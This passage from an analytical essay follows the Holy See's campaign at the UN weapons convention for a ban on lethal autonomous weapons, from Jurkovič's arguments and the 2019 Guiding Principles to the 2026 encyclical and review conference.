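5. Autonomous killing is therefore unlawful even without a new treaty.

The legal steps in Mauri's argument have some support. The jurist Antonio Cassese held that the clause lets a customary rule form with less state practice than usual if the sense of legal obligation is strong enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a similar view in 2000. Mauri still wants a treaty, because a written prohibition is clearer and more states would follow it.

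On the opposing reading, the Martens Clause fills gaps in the law and bans nothing by itself. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher say that it can at most "address lacunae in the law", and they see no gap for autonomous weapons because distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon. Many states told the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 proceedings on nuclear weapons, that the clause had no binding effect. Courts have mostly used it to confirm a result they could reach anyway, to interpret an unclear rule, or to reject the argument that whatever the law does not prohibit is allowed. Theodor Meron, another authority on the laws of war, accepts that the clause alone might count against a weapon, but only in extreme cases.

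The disagreement depends largely on what it means for the law to "cover" a weapon. If general rules are enough, the clause almost never applies, but if each new weapon needs a specific rule, every invention leaves a gap in the law and the clause becomes very powerful. Human Rights Watch takes the second view, since existing law deals with autonomous weapons only in general terms.

Even then, someone has to find out what public conscience dictates. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, in which 56 percent opposed developing and using the weapons. That is a slim majority for a rule meant to bind every state, and the sample averages fewer than twenty people per country. Jurkovič himself complained in December 2016 that "the public conscience seems to have become less sensitive" to the victims of war, and if he was right, it is a risky legal standard.

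Mauri's step from the clause to a duty of human deliberation is the weakest, because it assumes the moral conclusion that other states dispute. The clause gives the Holy See a good legal reason to ask for a ban, but it probably does not show that a ban already exists.

### The objections to a ban

At the GGE in April 2018, the European Union argued for relying on existing law. In EEAS's *Group of Governmental Experts Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018), the EU and its member states said that international law "fully applies" to all weapons. They urged governments to carry out the legal reviews required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, in which a state checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon before acquiring it. The EU did not call for a ban, but it said that humans should make the decisions to use lethal force and exert sufficient control over their weapons.

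The EU agreed with Jurkovič on much of the substance but differed on whether states could be trusted to apply the rules to themselves. A government reviewing its own weapon has an interest in approving it, and another government may judge the same weapon differently. A treaty would at least give states a common standard, although without inspections each state would still judge its own compliance.

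The EU also wanted a working definition of LAWS. Governments are unlikely to sign a ban without knowing which of their weapons it would prohibit. The EU said that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist, and it did not count automated or remotely operated systems as LAWS. The prohibition that the mission proposed in 2015 extended to automatic weapons that might escape human control, so the two were discussing different sets of weapons.

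In August 2018 the Holy See's delegate replied that "the starting point for a common understanding of LAWS should be the ethical implications", meaning that states should first decide what they find unacceptable and then define the weapons accordingly. This is sensible, and Protocol IV defines the lasers it bans partly by the harm that makes them objectionable. But with this approach, states that disagree about the ethics will also disagree about the definition.

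A further problem with banning development is that much of the technology is civilian. The EU warned against hampering research in high-technology industries. This objection would apply most strongly to the mission's 2015 idea of prohibiting research as well, since a method for recognising pedestrians can also help a weapon find people.

The strongest objection to the humanitarian case for a ban is that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. The United States submitted a paper to the GGE in 2018 on the "humanitarian benefits" of the technology, and some scholars argue that such weapons could be more precise than soldiers. If they are right, more civilians would die under a ban. A preventive ban would also stop anyone from finding out whether they are right, since the evidence would have to come from weapons that states had agreed not to build.

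Supporters of a ban can answer that armies could get most of the same precision from weapons with a human in charge. They also doubt that states would use autonomous weapons only where they are safest, such as in deserts or the deep sea. Human Rights Watch compares them to cluster munitions, whose defenders said armies could lawfully use them against an isolated target in the desert. Armies then used cluster munitions in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

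That history is a good argument for prohibiting a weapon outright, but it is awkward for the Holy See because the mission's definition of control depends on users keeping a weapon inside known boundaries. If armies can't be relied on to do that, the definition is a poor safeguard and the case for a ban is stronger than the one the mission made.

### Thirty states

Support for a ban grew slowly. Christian Today's *Killer robots in warfare won't bring peace, says Archbishop* gives a figure of at least 22 countries in November 2017. By October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted 30, including the Holy See. The list, which Mauri reproduces, includes Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Pakistan. Austria is the only European Union member on it, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel are missing. Under the consensus rule, any of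 those five could block a protocol.

China is on the list, but it supported only a ban on use, so it could have signed such a treaty and kept developing the weapons. A rival would have had to plan for China changing its mind, and the arms race that Jurkovič wanted to prevent could have continued even if every state complied with the treaty.

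## The 2019 Guiding Principles and what followed

In 2019 the CCW parties agreed on a set of guiding principles, which were much weaker than a treaty. The GGE had settled on ten "possible" principles in August 2018. It added one on human-machine interaction in August 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven at their annual meeting that November, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*.

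### Eleven principles and a missing phrase

The principles are not binding. They appear as the third of four annexes to the meeting's final report (United Nations, 2019). States affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government could accept all eleven and still argue for or against a ban.

The full text, with a criticism of each paragraph, is in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). (Article 36 is a British campaign organisation, as well as the treaty rule on weapons reviews.) Shortened, the principles are:

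- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including any LAWS.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. How much is needed, and of what kind, depends on the weapon and the setting.
- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, including through a responsible human chain of command.
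- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
- (f) States acquiring the weapons should consider hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists obtain them.
- (g) Risk assessment should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider using the technology to help uphold humanitarian law.
- (i) Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, which means treating it as if it were human.
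- (j) Discussions and policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

Nothing here proposes a prohibition. Principle (e) comes nearest, but it only restates a duty that many states already had.

The phrase "human control" is missing too. On 20 August 2019 the chair's draft would have had the GGE work towards a common understanding of it. Acheson (2019) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 6* that Russia tried to remove every reference to human control, ethics and morality. By the end of the next day's meeting, at 03:08 the following morning, the United States, France, Russia and Britain had kept "human control" out of the new principle, according to Acheson (2019) in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*. Austria, Brazil, Chile, South Africa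 and others tried unsuccessfully to restore it. The four governments that had kept it out accepted "consideration of the human element" elsewhere in the report.

France's objection is hard to explain. In April of that year, its defence minister, Florence Parly, had said France would not entrust life or death to a machine "beyond any human control", according to a Human Rights Watch survey of national positions.

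In November the parties gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. In August, delegates had left open whether the group would develop a "normative and operational framework" for the weapons or only consider one. They settled on asking for recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects" of a framework, according to *Report on Activities*, which Wareham and Kantack (2020) wrote for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. States could read this as progress towards a treaty or as more talk, depending on whether they wanted one.

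### No recorded response from Jurkovič

There is no known response by Jurkovič to the Guiding Principles. His last recorded speech on autonomous weapons was in March 2019, five months before the GGE completed them. He also spoke in November 2018, at the meeting that received the GGE's report containing the first ten principles, but the quotations in the press are about prohibition and prevention. Catholic Online, for instance, reported that he described precaution and "a responsible attitude of prevention" as the only options that would last.

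The Holy See came closest to responding in its intervention of 20 August 2019, but that dealt with the GGE's recommendations for its future work, a different part of the report. Human Rights Watch (2019) told the same meeting that the Holy See and a dozen states had raised the need to address ethical and moral considerations. It also complained that the draft set up work on law, technology and military matters while playing down ethics. So the Holy See's delegate was probably trying to keep ethics on the agenda, which Russia wanted it removed from that day.

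Wareham and Kantack name eleven states that repeated their support for a ban at the annual meeting that November, and the Holy See is not one of them.

In 2020 the GGE's chair collected written commentaries on the principles. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 28 of them, including one from the Red Cross and one from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but none from the Holy See. The Holy See's entry in the Human Rights Watch survey, published in August 2020, relies only on statements from 2013 to 2015. The mission could have sent the chair a commentary that was never publicly listed. But the available record contains no comparison by the Holy See between the principles and Jurkovič's demands, so any comparison has to use what he and his mission had said before the text was final.

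### The principles beside his demands

Neither Jurkovič nor anyone else had reason to dispute principle (a). Article 36 points out that no state in the talks had argued that humanitarian law did not apply. States disagreed about whether that law was enough. In November 2019 Russia and the United States said it was, and opposed both a treaty and weaker political measures. Principle (a) fits their argument at least as well as Jurkovič's.

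Principles (b) and (d) came closer to what Jurkovič wanted. Under principle (b), accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, which supports his opposition to legal personality for robots. Principle (d) calls for a responsible chain of command, but it does not provide the traceability he wanted because it requires no record of what the weapon did or who approved it.

Article 36 identifies a further gap, in that an army can make a commander formally accountable for a weapon with so much freedom of action that the commander could not reasonably be called responsible for the result. If a colonel signs off on a drone that will search a city for targets for a week, the signature may satisfy principle (d), but the deployment would not meet the condition on known surroundings in the mission's 2016 working paper.

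The Guiding Principles differ most from the Holy See's position on human-machine interaction. Principle (c) allows interaction to take "various forms" and come at "various stages of the life cycle", so a state could do most of it during development. Human Rights Watch summarised Dutch policy as holding that meaningful human control while programming a weapon is sufficient, without control over the selection and attack of targets. The Netherlands could have defended that policy under (c), but a weapon that nobody could stop after launch would still fail the Holy See mission's condition on supervision.

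Principle (c) also gives human-machine interaction a different purpose, which is to make the use of the weapon lawful. If a machine one day complied with the law unaided, (c) would give no reason for a person to decide on the attack, but the Holy See wanted a person to decide even then. This seems to me the deepest disagreement between the two texts, and better wording would not have removed it.

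Principle (i), against anthropomorphising, fits Jurkovič's denial that a machine could be a moral agent, but it also counts against some of the Holy See's arguments. Article 36 gives the example of objecting that autonomous weapons cannot apply the rule of proportionality, when the rule is an obligation on humans and a machine can neither keep it nor break it. The mission had made that objection in 2016, and in 2015 it had compared armed machines to psychopaths. It could have repaired the proportionality argument by saying that a commander cannot weigh the harm from attacks that a machine will choose later. That version is also stronger, because improving the software would not answer it.

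A ban on LAWS alone would not have conflicted with principle (j), on peaceful uses, but the mission's wider ideas might have. The mission had envisaged banning research in 2015, and in 2016 it worried about an unarmed repair robot in a nuclear plant. Article 36 considers the general fear that a ban would hamper peaceful uses overblown, and notes that the ban on blinding lasers had no effect on civilian technology.

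Jurkovič would have found principle (h) the hardest to accept. It rests on the humanitarian case for the weapons, and the United States was its main promoter. The Holy See could take some comfort from the opening paragraph of the principles, where states agreed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the GGE's work. But as Acheson observed, the August 2019 report does not mention human dignity.

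The principles settled little. The U.S. government's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) stated that they could guide states in the "responsible development and use" of the technology, whereas Jurkovič had asked states in April 2016 to prohibit both development and use.

### The mission after Jurkovič

In August 2021 the mission told the GGE that autonomous weapons could violate existing treaties. It said those treaties call for "interpretation, good faith and prudential judgment", which depend partly on the changing context of an operation, "for which the human person is irreplaceable". Catholic News Service quoted both passages.

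This is the mission's earlier argument from prudence, now based more firmly on law. If humanitarian law applies fully, as under principle (a), and applying it takes human judgment, then a weapon that leaves no room for judgment is already hard to reconcile with the existing rules. States that think a machine's output can be lawful without such judgment would reject the premise that applying the law requires it. The mission also saw a changing operational context as a reason to need a person, while under principle (c) context is one factor in deciding how much human involvement a weapon needs.

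Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the GGE ended 2021 without consensus on conclusions or recommendations. At the Sixth Review Conference that December, the Holy See's mission submitted a paper on turning ethical concerns into a framework, which took up the task the parties had set in 2019. Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) reports that the Holy See was disappointed by the GGE's "minimal progress" towards negotiations. The Holy See asked for a legally binding instrument and the promotion of peaceful uses of AI.

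Jurkovič had mostly asked for prohibition. The request for a binding instrument was easier for undecided governments to support, because such an instrument can prohibit some weapons and set conditions for others. It also addressed the concern behind Guiding Principle (j) while still calling for new law.

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero continued this approach. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that in March 2024 he told the GGE that human beings had to remain in control of decisions, and that he cited Pope Francis's message for that year's World Day of Peace. By August the GGE's chair had circulated a "rolling text", a draft the chair revises as the talks go on. In *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (2024), Balestrero called it "a valuable foundation upon which to build a shared understanding". The mission was now prepared to start from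 a diplomatic draft, whereas six years earlier the Holy See's delegate had wanted a common understanding to start from ethics.

In the same speech he called for a binding treaty and an immediate moratorium. The call for a moratorium was new. Its practical advantage is that a government can suspend its own programme even if Russia uses the consensus rule to block a protocol. However, a government that pauses alone still faces the arms-race problem.

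### The encyclical and the 2026 conference

Pope Leo XIV issued the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* in May 2026. An encyclical is a formal papal teaching letter and carries far more weight in the Church than a diplomat's speech in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quoted Leo's appeal for "clearly defined" responsibility throughout a system's life, covering its designers and developers as well as anyone who relies on it "for concrete decisions".

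Jurkovič had asked for much the same when he called for traceability, and Principle (b) also covers a weapon's whole life cycle. Leo's wording applies to more systems, because an officer can rely on a system for a decision without the system ever firing. It would cover a program that recommends targets to a human, which falls outside the usual description of LAWS. But Leo also asked for less. He called for regulation, in the form of "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare, and left open whether any weapon should be banned.

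States met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) explained beforehand that they were to consider material that could form the basis of an instrument on LAWS. By May, Human Rights Watch had counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument that would prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons. That number is not comparable with the thirty states listed in 2019, because those states wanted a ban. Not every supporter has a say in the CCW, either. Ghana and Namibia, both on the 2019 list, were not parties to the treaty.

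The Holy See brought a position paper to the conference. The focus on weapons that target people emerged after Jurkovič's time. A rule with that focus would mostly not apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, so navies would have less reason to resist it. The rule would also cover less than the mission's 2015 proposal.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the opening Monday. The conference ran over into Saturday morning, and Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not settle what the instrument would contain or whether it would be binding, so any one of the 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) could still prevent it from becoming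 a protocol at a later meeting.

In December 2016, Jurkovič asked the Review Conference for "honest negotiations". Ten years later, the parties could not agree to use the word "negotiations", but they had agreed to work on an instrument of some kind, which went further than the GGE's original task of exploring recommendations.

The delay matters more for Jurkovič's argument than for most, because he wanted a ban before armies used the weapons. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said in a statement quoted by Løvold that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield". If so, states can still prohibit the weapons, but a ban would come too late to prevent the first use of some of them.
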